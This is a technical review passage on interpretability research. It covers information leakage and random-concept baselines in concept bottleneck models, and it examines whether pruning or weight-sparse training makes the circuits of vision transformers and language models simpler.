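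Information leakage breaks that match. Suppose two species both have red wings, but the model gives "red wing" a value of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. Both values mean that a red wing is probably present, but the decision layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation would then attribute the distinction to red wings, even though both species have them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let c_i be the true value of concept i, ĉ_i its predicted value and y the class.

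- Task leakage occurs when I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y), so the predicted value carries more information about the class than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), so the predicted value carries more information about some other concept than the true one does.

Many recent models, including LF-CBM, compute their concept values with a single linear layer on top of a network's features. The decision layer is also linear, so the two layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the "linearity problem" in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", or with terms from Roman law, and the models still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

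Concepts can still matter in a model with two linear layers, however. A model with three concepts cannot reproduce every linear classifier on 2,048 features. Srivastava and colleagues worked out how the closest possible match depends on the number of concepts.

### How many random concepts are enough

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns concepts with no meaning at all. Start with d features f and any linear classifier on them, with the score w · f + b. Fill a matrix R, with k rows and d columns, with independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each of the k entries of Rf is then a "concept" that mixes all the features at random. Now fit the best possible linear score v · Rf + b′ to these random concepts. The squared difference between the two scores, averaged over images and over random choices of R, is at most

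λmax × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and exactly zero when k is d or more. Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which equals their variance in the direction where they vary most.

The proof has four steps:

1. The new score equals (Rᵀv) · f + b′. Choosing b′ well removes the average difference between the two scores. What remains is the variance of (w − Rᵀv) · f, which is at most λmax × ‖w − Rᵀv‖².
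2. Rᵀv is a weighted sum of the k random rows of R. By varying v, one can reach every vector in the subspace that these rows span. The smallest possible distance to w is therefore the length of the part of w that lies outside this subspace.
3. A random subspace favours no direction. With k of the d dimensions, it contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w on average and leaves out 1 − k/d.
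4. When k is at least d, the rows almost certainly span the whole space, so nothing is left out.

With a ResNet-50, 1,024 random concepts cut the bound to half of λmax × ‖w‖², and 2,048 bring the error to zero. Tapli and colleagues used more than that, 2,500 random strings, but they fitted their concept layer to the similarity scores of an image-text model instead of drawing it at random. Fewer concepts may be enough in practice, because the theorem concerns the classifier's scores, and a prediction can stay the same despite a fairly large error in them.

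One response is to make the concept layer nonlinear. Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU inside it and found that replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, from 85.47% to about 60%. The model therefore still classified most images correctly using meaningless concepts, whereas guessing would give 1% accuracy.

Sparsity is another response, because the theorem allows v to use every random concept. Suppose the features are f_1 and f_2, and the random concepts are f_1 + f_2 and f_1 − f_2. A class that needs only f_1 has weights (1, 0) on the features but (½, ½) on the concepts. With k random concepts, an exact reconstruction usually needs nonzero weights on nearly all of them. A limit of five nonzero weights per class should therefore make random concepts much less useful, which is partly why Srivastava and colleagues proposed NEC.

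### Random concepts with five weights per class

They tested this by comparing four concept bottleneck models with an untrained, random concept layer. The random layer had 1,024 concepts for the CIFAR datasets, 512 for CUB and 4,096 for ImageNet. These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5, using features from the image-text model CLIP:

| Dataset | Random | LF-CBM | LaBo | LM4CV | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
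| CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 53.72% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 14.64% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 3.77% | 59.74% |
| CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 3.63% | 60.38% |

Random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM's on all four datasets. With a looser limit, averaged over six settings from 5 to 30 weights per class, their accuracy rises to 77.45% on CIFAR-10 and 39.63% on ImageNet, while VLG-CBM's barely changes on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that sparsity restricts how much information a model can extract from meaningless concepts. Some still gets through, since random concepts reach 18.04% on ImageNet under the tighter limit, 180 times the accuracy of guessing. LM4CV, which has five concepts in total, does worse than random concepts on all four datasets.

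The results look different with networks that had already learned the task:

| Network and data | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

On CUB, random concepts beat LF-CBM's named concepts by more than 15 points and come within 8 points of the original network, which reached 76.70%. Five random concepts per species are nearly as good as five real ones. On this evidence, accuracy at an NEC of 5 can't be a good measure of how much meaning the concepts hold, as Srivastava and colleagues regard it, at least for this network.

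The likely reason is that the ResNet-18 had trained on CUB and already separated the species. In an idealised case, the network gives each of the 200 species its own direction in feature space, at right angles to the others. The value of a random concept for each species is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units. Each species has weights on only the five concepts, out of 512, where its value is most extreme, and each weight equals that value. The five values average about 2.9 in size, so an image of the species scores about 42 for the correct class, which is the sum of their squares. Its scores for the other 199 classes scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 6.5, and the highest of them would typically be around 18. The correct class therefore typically has the highest score by a wide margin, even though none of the concepts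 means anything.

Real features are noisier than this, but the pattern in the results is consistent with it. For Places365, Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet objects, not on scenes. Random concepts reached only 17.57% accuracy there, less than half of VLG-CBM's, while on CUB they reached about nine tenths of VLG-CBM's accuracy.

LF-CBM may do worse than random directions partly because it has fewer concepts to choose from. De Santis and colleagues list 208 concepts for their version on CUB, compared with 512 directions in the random layer. LF-CBM's concepts also copy CLIP's similarity scores, which may be correlated and so give the solver less variety.

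### Labels that give the class away

VLG-CBM beats random concepts in all of these comparisons, but De Santis and colleagues found that much of its advantage comes from how its training data is labelled. A language model first suggests concepts for each class. The object detector Grounding DINO then looks for each concept only in images of the classes it was suggested for, and the concept is labelled absent from all other images. If "black mask" was suggested only for the shrike, a black mask on any other bird is labelled "absent". A model that learns this concept has nearly learned to recognise shrikes, so the result is close to the earlier identity matrix, except that the features are named after concepts instead of classes.

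To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept in the VLG-CBM pipeline with a random dictionary word after the prefix "bird", as in "bird pizza", and left the rest unchanged. The prefix made the detector more likely to find the "concept" in some of the images. On CUB, the model reached about the same accuracy as the original network with an NCC of only 1.5, so one or two random phrases supplied nearly all the contributions to a typical class score. The model therefore scores better on sparsity than one that uses five concepts per class, even though its explanations are meaningless.

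They then had the detector look for every concept in images of all classes. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. With real concepts, this version of VLG-CBM reached 69.12% on CUB at an NCC of 5, compared with 75.79% for the original at an NEC of 5, which is a slightly stricter limit. De Santis and colleagues did not run this version on ImageNet because they estimated that labelling across all classes would take about 300 days on one graphics card.

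The wider labelling did not eliminate leakage. In this version of VLG-CBM, real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random words, and only under a strict NCC limit. In De Santis and colleagues' own M-CBM, real concepts had a clearer advantage at an NCC of 3 to 5, but none from about 10 upwards. They acknowledge that random words remain far more accurate than chance and that limiting NCC isn't enough to remove leakage.

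Their figures for how well the models predict concepts support the same conclusion. They measured the probability that an image with a concept gets a higher predicted value than an image without it, where guessing gives 50%. VLG-CBM with the wider labelling averaged only 62.03% on CUB, yet it identified the right species out of 200 in more than two thirds of the images. M-CBM averaged 90.04%. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model for naming and labelling, this fell to 74.49%, but accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell only from 73.70% to 71.40%. The comparison is rough because the two versions have different concepts and labels, but accuracy fell much less than concept prediction did.

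### Measuring leakage directly

Random words reveal leakage only indirectly, and several groups have tried to put a number on it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a score for task leakage close to Espinosa Zarlenga's definition:

max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. A second score compares how much information pairs of predicted concepts share with how much the true ones share.

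The first score subtracts one total from another, so it can miss a concept whose value encodes the wrong feature, if that feature carries the same amount of information as the right one. Suppose four equally common species have every combination of red or brown wings and hooked or straight beaks. If the value for "red wing" depends on beak shape instead, it carries one bit of information about the species, as much as a true "red wing" would. The score is therefore zero, even though the value gives no information about wing color. The second score would reveal the error only if the model also has a concept for the beak.

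Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare the losses. In the bird example, the result is one bit, which is the correct value. In synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount. However, a few estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

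This measure fails on the usual version of CUB. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains that most researchers use class-level labels, which are set by majority vote and are the same for every image of a species. Each species has a different combination of concepts, so the true concepts identify the species. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and the predicted concepts can't add any information about the species, however much they leak.

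Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a score called LEAK. They rank the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the class, then add them one at a time, weakest first. At each step they train two linear classifiers, one on the concepts' true values and one on the predicted values. LEAK averages the performance gaps in favour of the predicted values and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A high score means that even concepts that should be useless for the task help predict the class.

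| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Shapes3d contains synthetic images of coloured objects, and CelebA contains faces of celebrities. VLG-CBM has a sparse decision layer on all three datasets, but its leakage score ranges from almost none to nearly the maximum. The low score on Shapes3d does not count in its favour, because its predictions there were close to guessing. The low scores on CUB are probably due to the labels again. Debole and colleagues used the 112 concepts of the usual version, where the true concepts identify the species so well that predicted ones can rarely do better. That would explain why VLG-CBM scores 0.02 on CUB, even though it can classify the same birds with random words.

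LEAK also depends only on the concept values, since Debole and colleagues fit new classifiers to them. Making the decision layer sparser would not change the score of a model whose concepts are already fixed. The same is true of the two information measures. They describe the class information in the concepts, while NEC limits how many concepts a class can use.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem with class-level labels by going back to CUB's original annotations, which describe each photograph separately. The best classifier they trained on these true concepts identified species with only 37.5% accuracy. They then trained a standard concept bottleneck model on the same annotations, and a linear classifier fitted to its predicted concepts reached 57.16%. Leakage explains only part of the extra 20 points, because a single annotator labelled each image and made mistakes, and predicted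 values can express degrees, unlike yes-or-no labels. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the accuracy doesn't come from the named properties.

The leaked information seems to come mostly from the bird as a whole. Saralajew and colleagues used class-level labels to train versions of a model that could compute each concept only from a small patch of the image. A linear classifier on the predicted concepts was 72% accurate with an ordinary ResNet-50, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. The smaller patches also made the concepts harder to predict, so the drop is not entirely due to reduced leakage.

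One remedy is to round every predicted concept to yes or no before the decision layer, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This would remove the gap between 0.95 and 0.85 in the red-wing example. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concepts, accuracy fell from 57.16% to 52.06% in the model trained on individual photographs. It fell only from 69.03% to 68.45% with class-level labels, where the pattern of yeses and noes itself encodes the species.

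These problems affect much of the literature. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used CUB.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. Such a model can still respond correctly when a person corrects one of its concepts, if it has been trained to handle such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks.

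The first point is convincing for someone who wants an accurate model that people can correct, but the second is weaker. A model that uses only the true meaning of its concepts may be inaccurate, but those concepts still account for whatever it predicts. With leakage, "red wing" can appear at the top of a short list for reasons unrelated to wings, and the reader cannot tell. Even benign leakage is therefore a problem for the claim that sparse weights make a decision understandable.

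### What sparsity can and cannot rule out

A limit on the number of weights prevents a classifier from building a class's score out of hundreds of weak, random signals. If named concepts do much better than random ones at the same sparsity and on the same network, they must carry information that random directions lack. VLG-CBM passes this test on ImageNet with CLIP features, but only narrowly on CUB with the ResNet-18. That information may still be just the identity of the class, so researchers also need to put random names through the same labelling process.

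Sparsity does not limit how much information a single feature can hold. For example, if the 200 species of CUB are numbered from 1 to 200, a classifier could have a single feature x, the number of the species that some existing network predicts. Class c has weight 2c and bias −c². If x is 7, class 7 scores 98 − 49 = 49, classes 6 and 8 both score 48, and all others score less. The classifier makes the same predictions as the original network, with only one feature and one weight per class. All the classes share that feature, so it isn't a class detector, but its value is still only an arbitrary label for a species.

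QPM has no biases and its weights are all 0 or 1, which excludes this example but not a similar trick. Each species could have a different random set of five features from a pool of 50, so that each feature belongs to 20 species on average. Each feature would be the total probability that an existing network assigns to its species. When that network is certain of a species, that species scores 5 and every other scores at most 4, since no two sets are identical. This layer is exactly as sparse as QPM's, and its features would do well on two of the measures that Norrenbrock and colleagues use, because they are clearly on or off and a feature that responds equally to 20 species has a generality of 95%.

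Comparing the feature sets with the birds' visible attributes would show that they were assigned at random. Two random sets of five features from 50 share half a feature on average, or 10% of the set, however similar the species look. In QPM, the most similar species share 47.9% of their features. This difference is evidence that QPM's features mean something. The evidence comes from the attribute annotations, because the two layers are equally sparse.

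## What a sparse last layer leaves unexplained in the rest of the network

A sparse decision layer simplifies only the last step of a decision. Even if Wong and colleagues' layer scores "goldfinch" with 20 deep features, each feature is still the output of 49 convolutional layers with more than 20 million weights. Example images can show what a feature responds to, but not how the network computes it. Making the earlier layers sparse might simplify this computation too. Pruning a vision transformer did not simplify its computation, but results from language models trained with sparse weights are more encouraging.

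### Pruning a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning simplifies DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Its evaluation, IMPACT, compares networks at five levels: weights, single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, class circuits (the parts of the network behind the decision about one class) and saliency maps.

The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on. It then removes the 70% or 90% of each unit's incoming weights with the lowest products. The decision layer was pruned too, leaving each class with about 230 or 77 of its 768 weights. The pruned networks trained for two more epochs to recover accuracy, either on the correct labels or by imitating the original network's predictions. With labels, they reached 80.4% accuracy at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%, compared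 with 83.7% for the original network.

Fine-tuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang gave a dense copy the same extra training on labels as a control. Its accuracy fell to 81.6%, so fine-tuning alone could account for 2.1 of the 3.3 points lost at 70% sparsity. Zhang also scored how well the most important neurons separate their class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 in the 70%-sparse one and 0.773 in the dense control. Because the score fell at least as much without pruning, the loss came from fine-tuning.

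The weights did become more modular, meaning that the units split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Zhang's measure follows *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which found that large ImageNet networks are more modular than shuffled copies of themselves. Zhang divides the units in the fully connected part of each transformer block into 12 groups and adds up the share of each group's connection weight that goes to other groups. The modularity gap is how far this sum falls below the average for shuffled copies.

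The gap was 0.27 in both the original network and the dense control, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Averaged over the 12 groups, the share of weight leaving a group is about 2, 5 and 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. Most of the increase at 70% comes from which weights were removed, since the gap was 0.33 when Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place.

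### Extracting a class circuit

More modular weights do not necessarily make decisions simpler, so Zhang also extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belongs to one class. Most nodes are single activations, such as the output of one hidden unit, and DeiT-III has 74,160 nodes. Zhang sets every node outside the circuit to its average value, so it carries no information about the particular image.

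The search gives each node i a number m_i and keeps the node if m_i is positive. It minimises

average of −ln p + λ × Σ σ(m_i)

where p is the probability that the reduced network gives to the full network's yes-or-no decision about the class. The function σ increases smoothly with m_i, so the sum is a stand-in for the number of nodes kept, and λ sets the penalty for each.

Averaging out nodes shrinks the network's activations. LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, then amplifies the remaining activations, so a few nodes can replace many. Zhang prevented this by capping LayerNorm's amplification at its level in the full network.

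A circuit can also be smaller simply because it reproduces its network less well. Zhang measured this fidelity with Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a network assigns 30 of 100 images to a class, a circuit that never predicts the class agrees with the network on the other 70, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang trimmed every network's circuit to the smallest size that reached a common κ, which averaged 0.69 across classes.

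| Network | Modularity gap | Circuit size (% of nodes) | Difference from dense, in points (95% interval) | Classes with a smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | – | – |
| 70% sparse, imitation | 0.55 | 15.6 | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | 30 of 100 |
| 70% sparse, labels | 0.54 | 15.8 | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) | 31 of 100 |
| 90% sparse, imitation | 1.03 | 15.9 | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) | 35 of 100 |
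| 90% sparse, labels | 1.03 | 15.8 | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) | 32 of 100 |

The dense network's circuits contained about 11,000 nodes on average, and the pruned networks' circuits contained roughly 420 to 620 more. Fine-tuning explains part of the increase. In a separate comparison, the dense control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original network's, and the 70%-sparse network's were 0.58 points larger than the control's. Pruning also did not separate the classes, since nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up a slightly larger share of each circuit at 90% sparsity than in the dense network.

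### How far to trust the circuit sizes

A circuit's size means little if the circuit misses what its class depends on. To test this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without further training, then restored some of the removed weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside a class's own dense circuit reversed 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the correct class, summed over classes. When Zhang instead restored an equally large set of weights, taken from random nodes or from the circuits of other classes, this reversed at most 42%. For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the class's own circuit was restored. This is strong evidence that the circuits contain much of what their classes need.

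The absolute sizes are less reliable. On 20 of the classes, doubling λ shrank the dense circuits from 15.1% to 7.5% of the nodes. Even 7.5% would be more than 5,000 nodes, compared with about 20 features per class in a sparse decision layer. Two searches with the same settings also found partly different circuits, although the sizes agreed.

It is also uncertain whether pruning makes circuits larger, because pruned networks are more fragile. When Zhang set a random 10% of nodes to their average values, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse networks kept about half, and the 90%-sparse ones kept almost none. A method that replaces nodes with their averages may therefore need larger circuits for pruned networks. In another test, where removed nodes took their values from other images, the increase in circuit size remained at 70% sparsity but was no longer clear at 90%.

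The pruned networks had slightly smaller circuits in a few settings, including one that let LayerNorm amplify freely, but none of these decreases was statistically clear. The safest conclusion is that pruning did not make the circuits smaller. The results cover only DeiT-III and 20 classes on the related DeiT-B.

### Counting weights and counting nodes

Pruning removed weights throughout the network, which makes circuits look far simpler when measured by weight count. At 70% sparsity, pruned circuits have about a third as many weights as dense circuits, and at 90% they have about a ninth as many, but any fixed part of the network would have shrunk by about as much.

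Suppose the dense network had 1,000 weights. Its average class circuit holds 22.8% of them, or 228. At 70% sparsity, 300 weights survive and the circuit holds 24.2% of those, or about 73. At 90% sparsity, 100 survive and the circuit holds about 25. So the circuit has fewer weights as sparsity increases, although its share of the surviving weights rises slightly.

The number of units is a better measure of a reader's work than the number of weights. If ten units connect to ten others, the layer has 100 weights. Removing 70 of them leaves fewer connections to trace, but the reader still has to work out what up to 20 units respond to. The weight count has some value, because fewer connections can make each unit easier to analyse. But a lower count does not show that fewer units take part in the decision.

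Even a dense network can classify images accurately with a small share of its connections. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) kept fewer than 10% of the connections in a dense vision transformer and still recovered near-perfect accuracy on ImageNet classes.

The choice of unit also matters when comparing circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step of a mathematical proof. They found little overlap between circuits from a dense model and a 75%-sparse one when they compared groups of connections, but much more when they compared sets of attention heads. The overlap in attention heads also fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

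### Language models trained with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

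They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At the same accuracy on a task, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

Some of these circuits are small enough to follow completely. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

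Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen.

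The 16-fold difference is harder to interpret, because Gao and colleagues minimised the number of nodes in their search but reported the number of edges. As with the pruned vision transformer, a sparse model has fewer edges per node to begin with. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with new models and counted nodes. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Training with sparse weights therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes, but the 16-fold figure does not measure that reduction.

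Drori also found that the extracted circuits can behave differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model usually succeeded.

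The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Preventing LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining nodes made circuits much larger, but did not always make them more faithful. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not that sparse training fails. It is not yet known how much of sparse models' advantage would remain under a stricter search.

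### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights across a wide range of text. The method removes a weight and finds where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the effect of removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%.

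In the newest version of the study, 12% to 31% of the weights in two sparse models have a rule that passes on new text. The conference abstract gives 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for two dense ones. The newest version also tests whether a rule's score is stable across different samples of text, and the dense models' share falls to nearly zero on this stricter test.

This comparison doesn't depend on extracting a circuit, so it avoids the problems that Drori found. It also addresses the objection to counting weights, because it tests whether each remaining weight is easier to explain. But most of the weights in the sparse models still have no passing rule, and a rule that describes when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

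### Why training sparse may differ from pruning

Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a network's computation around the few available connections, while pruning removes connections from a network that was trained without that limit. If a unit can read from only a few others throughout training, it becomes hard to spread one concept over hundreds of units. In a densely trained network, the concept may already be spread out, and pruning leaves all those units in place. The pruning method Wanda also keeps the weights that best preserve each unit's output, whether or not they are used for many classes.

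The decision layers of Norrenbrock and colleagues show a similar difference on a smaller scale. Five features per class worked much better once the features had adapted to the sparse layer. Zhang's pruned networks had only two epochs to adapt, compared with 40 for Norrenbrock's models. They also kept 10% to 30% of their weights, far more than the 0.1% left in the sparsest language models. Longer fine-tuning or much greater sparsity might change the result.

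Sparsity introduced after training can help if the method does more than delete weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced a weight matrix W in a trained language model with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. To reproduce the original model equally well, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections and units than circuits from competing methods. The important difference may therefore be whether a method can form new units, not whether sparsity comes before or after training.

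In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead continued training existing language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They kept only about 0.4% of the attention connections without increasing the original training loss.

No one has yet shown that any of these language results hold for image classifiers. The closest evidence in Zhang's paper comes from Golechha and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to have more modular weights. The networks' circuits for each class became smaller, but the groups of units did not specialise more in particular classes. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would separate the effect of sparse training from the differences between images and text.

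The computation required is a serious obstacle to that experiment. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An image classifier might be small enough, since the transformer blocks of DeiT-III have about 85 million weights, of which only 8.5 million would be nonzero at 90% sparsity.
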